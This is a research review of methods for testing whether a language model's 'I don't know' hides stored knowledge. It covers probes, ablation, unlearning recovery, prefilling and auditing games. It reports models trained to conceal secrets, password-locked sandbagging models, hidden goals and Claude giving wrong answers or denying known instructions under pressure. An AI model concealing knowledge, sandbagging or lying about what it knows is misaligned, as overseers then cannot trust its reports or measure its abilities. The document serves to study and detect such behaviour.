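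Another check is to train a second probe on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues did this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), using probes that read only the question and predicted whether a model would answer it correctly. For two of the three models they tested, probes on another model's activations did about as well on factual questions as probes on the model's own. One reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions. Where they disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. Much of what the probes picked up was therefore common to all the models, such as how hard a question was. A probe that scores candidate answers needs the same check, since a second model may recognise Nan Shepherd even if the first doesn't.

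### Whether the model uses the information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that activations contain information about whether an answer is right, and the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that activations can contain leftovers from earlier stages of the calculation that later stages never use. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the model's output.

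A common method is to remove the direction that the probe found. The probe's weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The model then continues its calculation with the altered activations. Researchers often take a large drop in performance as a sign that the model needed the information, and no drop as a sign that it didn't.

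*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. For example, two numbers in the activations might both be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the probe reads only the first. Setting the first number to 0 disables this probe, but a new one can read the second. If the rest of the model uses the second number, its performance won't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the information didn't matter. If the model uses the first number, its performance will collapse even though the second still contains the information.

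Jiang tested this on small models trained for tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed a single direction, a newly trained probe was about as accurate as the original in almost every case. In one model that tracked the depth of nested brackets, removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe still predicted the depth perfectly.

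Jiang recommends repeatedly training a new probe and removing its direction until no linear probe does better than chance. The effect on the model should then be compared with that of removing the same number of random directions, since removing enough directions of any kind will damage the model. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the information look irrelevant. The longer procedure showed that the models did depend on it. In nine of ten cases, they lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 3.9% when random directions were removed.

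The repeated procedure also has limits. It often reached a cap on the number of directions before the probes' accuracy had fallen to chance. It also removes only information that a linear probe can read. One trained copy of a model still solved its task perfectly after the probes had fallen to chance, so it must have had the information in some other form or place. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so the results may not apply to memories of authors and books.

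A researcher can also copy activations from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. Suppose the model is asked to judge proposed authors of *The Living Mountain*, and it accepts Nan Shepherd and rejects Muriel Spark. In the Spark run, the researcher then replaces the part of the activations that the probe reads with the same part from the Shepherd run. If the model now accepts Spark, the copied information affects how it judges proposed answers. The model may still not use that information when it has to come up with a name itself.

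Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations or subtracts it, can test recall more directly. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers find a direction for refusals by comparing a model's average activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it accepts. A researcher could try the same with disclaimers, using questions about other books to find the direction that separates "I don't know" from an answer. They would then subtract that direction while the model answers the question about *The Living Mountain* and see whether it names Nan Shepherd. Because nobody would have supplied her name, a right answer would be better evidence of recall than any probe score. But steering can affect several parts of the computation at once and may also make the model guess more, so the researcher would need to measure the guess baseline with the same direction subtracted.

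## Recovery by fine-tuning

Unlike steering, fine-tuning has a lasting effect on the model. Suppose a model says it doesn't know who wrote *The Living Mountain*, but names Nan Shepherd after a researcher fine-tunes it. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, which researchers call elicitation, or it may have taught the model the answer. If Shepherd's name appeared in the training examples, the correct reply doesn't show that the model already knew it. Leaving her name out isn't always enough, since training on other Scottish writers could improve the model's guesses.

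Most research on this problem comes from work on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular facts from a model, such as how to make a weapon. Someone checking whether unlearning worked has much the same question as someone who doubts a model's claim not to know something, namely whether the model still stores an answer it doesn't give.

### Fast relearning

One test is to retrain the model on the missing facts and measure how quickly it learns them. If it needs only a few steps, it may have kept some trace of them. But Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this test has no reliable baseline. A model may regain a fact in 20 steps because its weights still hold it, or because any model would learn that fact in 20 steps.

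Relearning can make it look as if a model had knowledge all along when it didn't. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers trained without one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At first they recognised none of the pictures in that class. After one relearning procedure, they recognised between 20% and 89% of them.

To distinguish recovered information from newly learned information, researchers can run the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the information. *UNO* (2025) does this with image-generating models, comparing each model made to unlearn data with one retrained without that data. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models regained less than the retrained model learned, so their recovery is no evidence that they had kept anything. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model regained more than the retrained model learned,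 which suggests that some information had survived.

A researcher can retrain a small image generator without one kind of picture, but retraining a large chatbot without text about Nan Shepherd would be far too expensive. Deeb and Roger use a different design for language models.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start by defining what it would mean to remove a fact. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine many alternative histories, half with each date, and suppose that a developer trains a model in each one and then unlearns the date. If the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from a model's weights which history it came from. In symbols,

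$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

*Y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the weights after the original training, and *U* is the unlearning process. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess, because a model with a rough idea of modern history could, for example, rule out most wrong dates.

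Deeb and Roger estimate indirectly how much information remains in a model after unlearning. They unlearn a set of independent facts and split it at random into two parts, T and V. They then fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. Because the facts are independent, learning T shouldn't help the model guess V. But the same unlearning suppressed both parts, so if it only hid the facts, training the model to answer T may also make it able to answer V again.

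They tried this on Llama 3 8B with four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century took place.
- MMLU covers academic subjects, which they grouped so that T and V had little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped has 785 questions on dangerous biology and cyberattacks, left after they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested skills.
- Random Birthdays gives invented people random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

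In each case, they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157, and then repeated the experiment with a different choice of V. They measured the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For the three sets of facts that Llama had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested, provided the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. Most of the facts were therefore still in the weights.

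The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which matters when the questions have four options. For example, if the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate is 88%. Guessing would score 25% on average, so the unlearned model has recovered (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or about 81%, of the original's lead over guessing, which is still most of it.

For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger also trained the original Llama on T without first teaching it any of the facts. It scored 31.2% on V in the best of several training settings, so some of the small difference from 25% is probably luck. Training on T evidently taught the model very little about V.

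The birthdays were also harder to recover. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. The unlearned models must therefore have scored below 35%, since the original model can't score more than 100%. That is close to the score of the model that had never learned the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored superficially and are easier to remove. An earlier version of their paper reported recovery on the birthdays too, but the list accidentally contained some names twice, with different birthdays. Once they corrected it, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

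They then tested the method on a model certain to have kept the facts. They taught it the birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then made it unlearn some of them while allowing only the second half to change, so the first half still held everything it had learned. After the unlearning, the model scored 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on other people's. Training on T brought the score on the suppressed birthdays back to 83%.

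A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. If a model hid each fact in a different part of its weights, training it to reveal some of them might not make it reveal the rest. The design can therefore give strong evidence that a model stores a fact, but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Sondej and Yang (2025) later used the same design in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They unlearned facts from a shortened version of WMDP-Deduped with a more selective method, retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. On biology questions, their method lowered the score after retraining by 80 times as much as the best older method did. Since a score can't fall by more than 100 points, the older method must have lowered it by 1.25 points at most. But the new result shows that retraining doesn't bring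 back every suppressed fact.

Sondej and Yang also found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cyberattack questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. The model may have learned from T that long answers tend to be right, which would raise its score on V without any knowledge of cyberattacks. To avoid this, a researcher testing a disclaimer can ask an open question, such as who wrote *The Living Mountain*, and give the same fine-tuning to an older model whose training data included nothing about the book.

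### Withheld or damaged

There may be different reasons why a model didn't give a fact that was clearly in its weights all along. Sondej and Yang argue that unlearning often damages general concepts that many facts depend on. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris because it has lost that fact, or because it has partly lost the meaning of "capital". By their measure, unlearning the French capital weakened the model's recall of the Spanish capital 84% as much as its recall of the French one. Retraining on other facts could then repair the shared concept and so restore the model's ability to answer "Paris".

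They support this with 50 unlearning runs. Retraining could undo only the unlearning that happened after the model's general performance had begun to drop, though a drop of 0.1% was enough. Deeb and Roger had allowed a drop of up to 5%, which might explain why they recovered so much.

If this is right, a model could truthfully say "I don't know" and still give the answer after retraining, because it had stored the fact but lost the ability to retrieve it. Most chatbots haven't been through unlearning, so they won't have this particular damage, but ordinary training can have a similar effect.

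Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them, until it answered nearly all the questions correctly. They then trained it on 20,000 more people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10%, and it later rose only to about 20%. To see what the model had kept, they fine-tuned it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, and it got 96% right. The drop was even larger than these figures show, because the 10% and 20% measured accuracy on only the first token of each answer, while the 96% measured accuracy on the whole answer.

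Nobody had trained this model to conceal anything. Zheng and colleagues explain the drop as a loss of "task alignment", meaning the model still had the facts but no longer applied them to the questions. If it had replied "I don't know" at that point, the reply would have been true, unless another prompt could have brought out the answer.

A model can even recover forgotten facts while being trained on something else. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model two groups of facts, A and B, and then trained it only on new facts whose answers overlapped with those of B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly and permanently declined. The new training data contained nothing about A, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse.

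To explain this, they built a very simple model of memory in which all questions have something in common. Early in training, the activations for an old fact *a* change at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\, \bar{\delta}$$

where *α* is how much the questions have in common and *δ̄* is the average error signal from the new facts. Neither depends on the particular fact, so all the old facts shift in the same direction. The shift favours the new answers, which is why the answers to A stop coming out, but the differences between the old facts survive. Even at the lowest point, the simple model still ranked the correct answer to most of the facts in A above the other answers of the same kind.

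The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the activations to a fixed size. A large shift shared across facts therefore shrinks the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with those too, and further training reverses it. The lasting decline comes from smaller changes to individual facts, which keep building up. Palit and colleagues also tested this explanation on a pretrained language model, where removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts.

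If a researcher tested the model during the collapse, it would be unable to answer questions about A. After more training on unrelated facts, it would answer many of them. The model was never hiding what it knew, though the recovery might make it look as if it had been.

### How much the training taught

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to separate elicitation from teaching by measuring how much a model takes in from its training examples. They use the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If that probability is *p*, the loss in bits is −log₂ *p*, so a probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4 bits and a probability of 87% gives a loss of 0.2 bits.

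They record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. Excess description length, or EDL, is the sum of these losses minus what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's loss on example *i* when that example first appears in training, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average loss on examples it wasn't trained on.

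Suppose a model has losses of 4, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 bits on four examples, and its final test loss is 0.2. Then

$$\text{EDL} = (4 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) - 4 \times 0.2 = 4.6 \text{ bits}$$

Another model also starts at 4 bits and finishes at 0.2, but its loss falls by only 0.1 with each example. That takes 39 examples, with a total loss of 81.9 bits, so

$$\text{EDL} = 81.9 - 39 \times 0.2 = 74.1 \text{ bits}$$

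Testing the two models only before and after training would give identical results. But the model with an EDL of 4.6 bits needed very little information from its examples, which suggests that it already had the ability and only had to learn which kind of answer to give. For instance, a model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example could be enough to show which kind is expected. The other model's EDL of 74.1 bits suggests that training taught it the ability.

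Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL grows as they add training data. The EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation, because later examples add little, but in teaching it may rise for a while as the model puts together what it needs. They report that in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, first teaching a model to multiply reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

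However, the number of examples a model needs also depends on how it is trained. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, the model that needed four examples might have needed 39. Researchers therefore have to use the same training procedure for every model they compare. Donoway and colleagues also warn that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not knowledge.

Learning the answer format can also confuse the result. Suppose every training answer begins "The author of this book is", which the model doesn't expect. If those words add 10 bits to the loss on the first example and almost nothing afterwards, they add about 10 bits to the EDL even if the model already knew every author. A model that knows none of the authors will also improve quickly at first as it learns the opening words, which can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss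 only on the answer itself, here the author's name.

Even then, a low EDL can be misleading when the facts are independent. If a model has never learned who wrote any of the books, training on some of them won't help it with the others. Its test loss will stay high, and its EDL will be close to zero, as Donoway and colleagues show for random labels. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if the model also gets much better on held-out facts. For a question like the one about Nan Shepherd, most of the evidence comes from the held-out test. EDL is more useful for skills such as multiplication, where training on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

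### Answers already within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one by what the model could do before the training. A model's "accessible support" is their term for the behaviours it can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and searching. Training that makes some of these behaviours more common is elicitation, and training that adds new ones is creation.

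Elicitation in this sense can change a model's answers dramatically. When developers reward a model for good replies but also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, the best trade-off between two replies *a* and *b* satisfies

$$\ln \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \ln \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

where *p* is a reply's probability before training, *q* is its probability afterwards, *R* is its reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model names Nan Shepherd 1% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 99%. If the correct answer earns one more point than the disclaimer and *β* is 0.2, the model will name her about 60% of the time after training. It was already able to produce the name, so Li and Liu would count this as elicitation.

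Their account suggests resampling the original model many times before training it, which takes little compute. If Shepherd's name appears more often than guessing would explain, the model could already retrieve it without training.

If the model always withholds her name, resampling won't reveal it, and Li and Liu might then describe the model's later success as creation. They are describing what a model can do in practice, while the held-out test measures what its weights contain.

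### What the original model could have said

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to say who wrote some books, then asks about others whose authors it had claimed not to know. It gets 60% of them right. A similar model that had never read about these books gets 20% right after the same training. By the usual correction for guessing, the first model had stored the answers for (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or half, of the books. If it correctly names Nan Shepherd as the author of one, the chance that it had stored that answer is 50 in 60, or about 83%.

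That is good evidence about what the model had stored, but it doesn't show that the disclaimer was false. The model that names Shepherd has different weights from the one that output "I don't know", and the original might have been unable to name her in response to any reasonable prompt.

One answer is that the original model could already give Shepherd's name but was disposed to withhold it, and that light training on unrelated data removed this disposition. The data can't have supplied the name, and a few small updates seem unlikely to build a new ability.

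Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can reveal knowledge a model already had. Zheng and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples giving it the identity of a completely obedient assistant. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. The ten examples were about identity, so they are unlikely to have taught the model what it then said about dangerous subjects. Similarly, training the smaller Qwen model to be honest about unrelated subjects raised the share of censored facts it revealed from 26% to 73%.

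But in both cases, the researchers already had good reason to think the model was withholding something, because its developers had trained it to refuse certain requests or avoid certain subjects. Without such a reason, recovery doesn't show that fine-tuning removed a disposition to withhold answers. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained on biographies recovered 96% of its answers, even though it had never had a reason to withhold them.

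Training on unrelated questions can also give a model a new way to use what it has stored. For example, the questions that Allen-Zhu and Li used for fine-tuning contained no facts about the people in the test, but they taught the models to retrieve stored facts when answering questions. Fine-tuning can improve answers even in models that were not withholding knowledge.

How much an unlearned model recovers can depend on the text used to retrain it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that tests unlearned models after retraining them on text more or less related to the missing facts. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much of the original model's answer it reproduced. On questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, one unlearned model scored 0.08 before retraining. It scored 0.26 after training on closely related text that didn't contain the answers, 0.17 after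 general college biology, and 0.15 after *Lorem Ipsum*, a meaningless Latin filler text.

*Lorem Ipsum* can't teach a model biology, so the gain from fine-tuning on it is the hardest to explain as teaching. But that gain may not show much recovered knowledge either, because unlearning had left the model writing garbled text, and the score rises when the model writes normal sentences again. On questions about famous people, fine-tuning on *Lorem Ipsum* lowered the scores of all three unlearned models tested. Fine-tuning on text closely related to the unlearned material recovers more, but it may also help a model guess the answers.

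A researcher can test whether fine-tuning only removed a reluctance to answer by checking the model's accuracy on questions it was already willing to answer. Suppose that, before training, the model answers 600 of 1,000 held-out questions, gets 70% of those right, and says it doesn't know the other 400. If training only removes a reluctance, the model should start answering the 400, and its accuracy on the 600 should stay near 70%. If accuracy on the 600 rises to 85%, training has also improved the model's recall, and some of the new answers to the 400 may have been beyond the original model. Even if accuracy on the 600 doesn't change, training might have repaired something that only the 400 depended on. The researcher should therefore also try to get the same answers from the original model, using a prompt that gives no information about those answers.

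## Testing the methods on models known to hide an answer

When a model says "I don't know" and later gives the right answer, researchers have no record of whether it knew the first time, so they can't measure how often any of these methods is right. One remedy is to test the methods on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as concealing a fact.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that to test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that they don't yet have them. Guessing the labels can distort the results. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) pools studies of software for detecting lies in people's words. Reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher in studies where researchers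 couldn't verify who was lying than in studies where they could.

### Hiders, honest models and the base rate

A researcher can invent a book and its author, train a model on text that names the author, and then train it to say it doesn't know who wrote the book. A good method should recover the name from this model. It should also be tested on a matched model that had the same training to say it doesn't know but never saw the author's name, so its claim is true. If the method flags both models' claims as false, its flags are not evidence that a model knows the answer.

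The true-positive rate is the share of hiders that a method flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest models that it flags by mistake. To see why both matter, take some invented numbers. A method catches 80% of hiders and wrongly flags 20% of honest models, and one disclaimer in ten is false. Of 1,000 disclaimers, 100 are false and the method flags 80 of them. The other 900 are true and it flags 180 of those. The share of its accusations that are right is

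$$\frac{80}{80 + 180} \approx 0.31$$

or about 31%. Improving the true-positive rate hardly helps. If the method caught every hider, 100 of its 280 accusations would be right, or 36%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 5% would do far more, because 80 of 125 accusations would then be right, or 64%.

The true-positive rate also depends on how the model hides what it can do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a method that looks for unusual patterns in a model's results on individual test items. The threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of 171 genuine models. In one group of runs, the method caught 10 of 11 cases of sandbagging aimed at particular items, but only 2 of 11 cases in which the model underperformed evenly across items. If one model in ten were sandbagging, about half of the accusations would be correct if the sandbagging were of the first kind, and about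 17% if it were of the second.

### Three models that use a fact and won't admit it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while concealing it:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never say it. The word itself doesn't appear in their training data, so they have to work it out from example hints.
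- The Secret Side Constraint model receives an ordinary question plus an instruction in Base64, a way of encoding text. It follows the instruction but doesn't reveal what it says.
- The User Gender models answer as if the user were always a woman or, in the other version, always a man. Asked how much iron the user needs, for instance, the first recommends 18 mg a day and the second 8 mg. Asked for the user's gender, they decline to give it.

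Only the User Gender models come close to falsely claiming not to know something. One of their replies begins "I have no information about your gender". A Taboo model typically replies that it can't reveal the word, which is a truthful refusal that acknowledges there is a word.

To test each method, the researchers gave its output to a smaller model, the auditor, along with a question and the secret-keeper's reply. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and asked it to guess the secret. The table shows how well it guessed when the question asked for the secret directly. For the encoded instruction, the figure is a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. For the other secrets, it is the percentage of single guesses that were right.

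| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Reply at high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Reply with random noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Best reading of the activations | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Reply with its opening words supplied | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
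| Model writes the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The last two methods did best. In prefilling, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In the other, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. Nearly every method failed to uncover the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked notably better.

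Prefilling was also sensitive to wording. In a preliminary test on the User Gender models, ten openings gave success rates from 45% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Cywiński and colleagues rightly chose the best opening on separate data before running the main test. A researcher who tried only one opening could easily have concluded that the models were hiding nothing.

The researchers read the activations in several ways, one of which breaks them into components and gives the auditor a short description of each active component. When the secret was the user's gender, these descriptions raised the auditor's success on everyday questions from 52% to 85%. The same kind of descriptions, taken from the original model before the secret training, left it at 50%, so the auditor probably wasn't relying on clues in the questions themselves. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model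 to answer questions about another model's activations, and reports better results on the same secrets than earlier tools for reading activations.

There was no such control for prefilling. Any model that has to finish the sentence "your gender is" will name a gender. The results average the female and male versions, so a model that always named the same gender would score only 50%. The 95.5% score is therefore evidence that prefilling brings out the secret. But an auditor with a single unknown model would get an answer whether or not there was a secret. The study measured how well the methods identify a secret that the auditor already knows exists, so it gives no false-positive rate for accusing a model of hiding something.

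### What using a fact adds

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For the User Gender models, they wrote 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on the user's gender and can't be worked out from the question, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The original model did about as well as guessing. The trained models did about as well as the original model did when it was told the user's gender at the start of each question.

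This evidence differs from that of the earlier tests because the denied fact affects how the model does a task that doesn't ask for it. For example, a researcher could take a model that says it doesn't know who wrote *The Living Mountain* and ask it to shelve the book among ten others, alphabetically by author. If the model puts it between Walter Scott and Robert Louis Stevenson, that suggests it used some knowledge of the name. A blind guess would pick that place about 9% of the time, since there are 11 places on the shelf, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with several different sets of books.

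Cywiński and colleagues conclude from these scores that the models are aware of their secrets, but the scores don't establish that. A model that uses a fact in one reply may not draw on it when it denies knowing it in another. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which would explain why reading the activations worked less well than prefilling. The gender result is more suggestive, because the 87% came from activations on words such as "my" in the questions that asked for the user's gender.

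### Ten models, some of them sandbagging

An auditor who isn't told whether there is a secret has a harder job. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up that situation at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models for a practice game and five for the final game, with two sandbagging models and three benign ones in each. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models.

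The sandbagging models were password-locked, meaning they performed worse unless the prompt contained a particular string or format. The password had to raise the score on at least one task by at least 10 percentage points, and it couldn't contain any help with the task. A higher score with the password therefore proved that the model had the ability, just as a neutral rewording can prove that a model could report a fact. The benign models were allowed to have odd habits, but they couldn't perform much worse than the models they came from.

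In the practice game, the auditors caught one sandbagger, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the benign models. They did much worse in the final game. The table gives their stated probability that each model was sandbagging, before and after they were allowed to train the models.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
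| Oak | sandbagged on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign, a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have got two or three right per phase on average. In the first phase they accused all three benign models and wrote that they would deploy only Cedar, which was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model, but the direction of the errors is clear enough.

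The auditors' most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. They had the original Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted model for comparison. They expected Yew to be more capable because it looked bigger, so they read its ordinary failures as deliberate. The same could happen with disclaimers, since a researcher who assumes that a large model must know who wrote a book will find its "I don't know" suspicious.

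New prompts also misled the auditors, who tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual jumps in the scores. Some of the benign models improved more than Cedar did, and different benign models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model did not reliably show what was normal. When someone rewords a question until a model stops claiming not to know the answer, the same rewordings may help an honest model nearly as much.

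Linear probes trained to tell honest from dishonest statements gave high scores on Cedar across many tasks. The scores fell when the password was present, as expected if the probe was responding to the sandbagging. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered its probe, and the probe for Oak didn't work. The auditors didn't trust the Cedar signal enough to act on it, although it was correct.

### Elicitation worked better than detection

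In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much its score rose. This brought out the full performance of every sandbagger anyone tried it on. The auditors caught Cedar because its scores rose most on the tasks where it had been holding back most. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, but when the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 points.

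Some benign models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Almost every model rose to nearly 100% on noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could learn to win by copying the moves in the example. Even Oak's 35-point gain can't all have come from hidden ability, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which makes any gain look larger.

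Training that also improves honest models can still remove sandbagging, but improvement after such training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for measuring what a model can do, and are much more cautious about using it to identify sandbaggers.

They also point out that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. Both sandbaggers in the final game were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. Training a model to imitate a weaker one may also teach it to underperform by reflex, without understanding that it is doing so. The game also leaves a gap for the present question, because these models hid skills by giving bad answers and none was trained to claim ignorance of a fact.

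Asking a model whether it is sandbagging needs the same controls. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three and Llama 3.1 8B to six, while three other models made no such mistakes. One of Llama 3.3 70B's false confessions was that it sandbags on hacking puzzles when it has tools, which is what Oak, a model made from it, actually does. The same confession from Oak would be almost no evidence, because the original model also gives it.

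### Taking away the reason to lie

Wang and colleagues, at Anthropic, needed cases where they could be confident that a model knew what it was misreporting. They used five settings and checked the model's knowledge mainly by removing the pressure to lie and seeing whether it then told the truth.

In the Harm Pressure setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the question is neutral, but wrongly when the user hints at a harmful purpose. In another setting, taken from the MASK benchmark, the pressure comes from a role the model has to play. Neither setting involved special training. The neutral question adds no information about the answer, so comparing the model's answers with and without the pressure is close to the ideal test for a false disclaimer.

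This way of selecting questions has a weakness when there are only two options. The researchers kept questions that the model got right in the neutral version and wrong in the version that hinted at harm. A model that doesn't know the answer might guess differently when the wording changes, and some of those cases would pass the selection. Requiring 15 right answers in 20 removes guesses that vary between attempts, but not a guess that the model repeats every time. Counting the questions that went from wrong to right would help estimate how many cases are changed guesses. If 300 questions went from right to wrong and only 40 went the other way (invented numbers), changed guesses could account for roughly 40 of the 300 and the hint of harm for the rest.

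Harm Pressure also gives the model no chance to claim that it doesn't know. Claude often refused the harmful versions of the questions, so the researchers supplied an opening bracket to make it choose a letter. They could then measure wrong answers, but not whether the same pressure would have led Claude to say it didn't know.

The other three settings used specially trained models, and the researchers are less sure about two of them. One model solves maths problems properly only when it sees a password. Without the password it normally gets them wrong, and it might believe its wrong answers. To test this, the researchers had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user said the solution was wrong in 77% of cases where it was, but also in about 40% of cases where it was correct, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.9. Showing the model its own solutions and asking whether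 they contained false statements worked better. This method scored a solution with a falsehood higher than one without in 87% of pairs. In another setting, a model has a hidden goal and denies it, and Wang and colleagues say they can't be sure how well it understands that goal.

In the remaining setting, the model does falsely deny knowing something. Building on the work of Cywiński and colleagues, the researchers trained Claude to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of any. In the printed example, Claude says that it isn't aware of a "secret side constraint". The evidence that it has the information is again that it uses it, here by following instructions in the same cipher that weren't in its training.

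Asking the model itself whether a quoted reply contained a falsehood ranked a lie above a truthful reply 82% of the time on average across the five settings. On ordinary conversations, most versions of this test flagged about 5% of replies, some of which did contain errors. Few ordinary replies are disclaimers, so this low rate may not hold for them. Someone who wants to use the test on "I don't know" would have to measure how often it flags true disclaimers.

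### From trained concealment to ordinary disclaimers

Most of these models conceal things because they were briefly trained to. When an ordinary chatbot says "I don't know" too often, it is more likely because its developers trained it to be cautious about many subjects at once. The methods will probably perform differently on the two kinds of model.

Concealment that researchers add at the end of training may be fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most of the behaviours trained into model organisms. A method could therefore seem to uncover hidden knowledge when any further training would have done the same. Wang and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning on computer code, general instructions and web text, and found that training for honesty worked clearly better. Caution learned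 over much longer training might resist both kinds of fine-tuning.

Narrow training can also leave traces that make a secret too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations. Reading the Taboo models' activations worked unrealistically well because training had biased them towards the secret. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat. A fact picked up from a few pages among billions, such as who wrote *The Living Mountain*, would leave no such bias.

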